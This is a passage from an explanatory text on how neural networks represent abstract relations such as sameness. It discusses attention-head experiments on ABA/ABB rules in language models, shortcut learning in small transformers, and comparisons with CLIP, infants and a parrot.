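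The attention patterns fit this account. For example, the abstraction heads at the third item attended mainly to the first item in ABA and to the second in ABB.

For causal evidence, Yang and colleagues copied activations between prompts in which the same token played different roles. Consider two shortened prompts with one complete example each:

| Prompt | Complete example | Incomplete example | Correct answer |
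|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat dog cat | key hat | key |
| ABB | dog cat cat | hat key | key |

In both prompts, the complete example ends with "cat" and the correct answer is "key". If a head's output at "cat" carries the role B in the ABB prompt, copying it into the ABA prompt should push the model towards "hat". Copying the word "cat" or the answer "key" could not have this effect. The experiment found this shift for the abstraction heads at the end of each example and for the induction heads at the end of the prompt. To identify the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens in the incomplete example.

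The scores measure how far the model's preference moved towards the predicted token, not how often its answer changed. Ablation provides further support, as removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all heads were gone.

The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were most alike when the roles matched, but they also contained some information about the particular tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the model as only approximately carrying out the three steps. They suggest that the leftover information might explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

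### Learning a shortcut instead

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the same two patterns to find out when such roles develop. They averaged the difference between the states for ABA and ABB at the third item and added it to the state in a new prompt. The *flip rate* is how often this made the network give the other rule's answer.

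One experiment varied how many tokens occurred in only one role during training. When every token had a fixed role, a network could recognise the rule from the third token alone, without comparing tokens. If "cat" was always an A, an example ending in "cat" had to be ABA. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no fixed roles to almost zero.

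Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been A were now B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if all the roles had been fixed in training, while networks with larger vocabularies still answered correctly. With thousands of tokens, learning the role of each one is probably harder than learning to compare them. The ordinary test could not distinguish a network that compared items from one that had learned a cue correlated with the rule, which is much like the worry about pigeons.

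Other kinds of variety in the training data also raised the flip rate. With two rules, the rate was 5% for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% for 500 or more. Training on ten rules raised it to 95% even with 100 tokens. A network without attention also reached 100%, so a network does not need attention to form states that carry the rule.

However, the small transformers developed only the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found, not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They instead applied the rule by rotating the states of the incomplete example's tokens.

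### A relation or a procedure that respects it

A procedure can give the right result for every pair of objects, including new ones, without producing a state that represents sameness. *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* raises this point about infants, who extend a learned response to new pairs of identical items but may lack the separate symbol for sameness that adults have.

Tong and Pehlevan's hand-built network is close to such a procedure. Two of its units together compute $|s_1 - s_2|$, which is 0 for equal objects. For unequal objects, the value depends on which objects they are, so it measures the distance between them rather than simply indicating that they differ. This is enough because the network only has to produce one answer about one pair.

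In the matching task, CLIP's states carry information about whether the two objects in a pair are the same, the network uses that information in a further comparison, and an intervention can make it treat two identical objects as different. The states therefore meet the conditions of information, use and misrepresentation for a relation. The main remaining uncertainty is whether they represent sameness or the amount of variety, because two objects are the same exactly when the pair contains no variety. Displays with more objects could distinguish these possibilities. If one of 16 objects is the odd one out, the display has little variety but its objects are not all the same.

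These states also seem to represent less than some animals can report. According to *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*, a parrot called Alex could say whether two objects had the same colour, shape or material. A single direction for "different" does not indicate whether a pair differs in colour or in shape, although CLIP's earlier layers contain the information needed to work this out.

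The language model's abstraction heads compare tokens through dot products, and their output represents the result as a role that later heads use. This is good evidence that the model represents which earlier item the third one repeats. It is weaker evidence that the model represents sameness itself, because ABA and ABB both contain a repetition, and Yang and colleagues did not compare them with ABC, in which nothing repeats. A state shared by ABA and ABB but absent from ABC would be a better candidate for representing that two items are the same.
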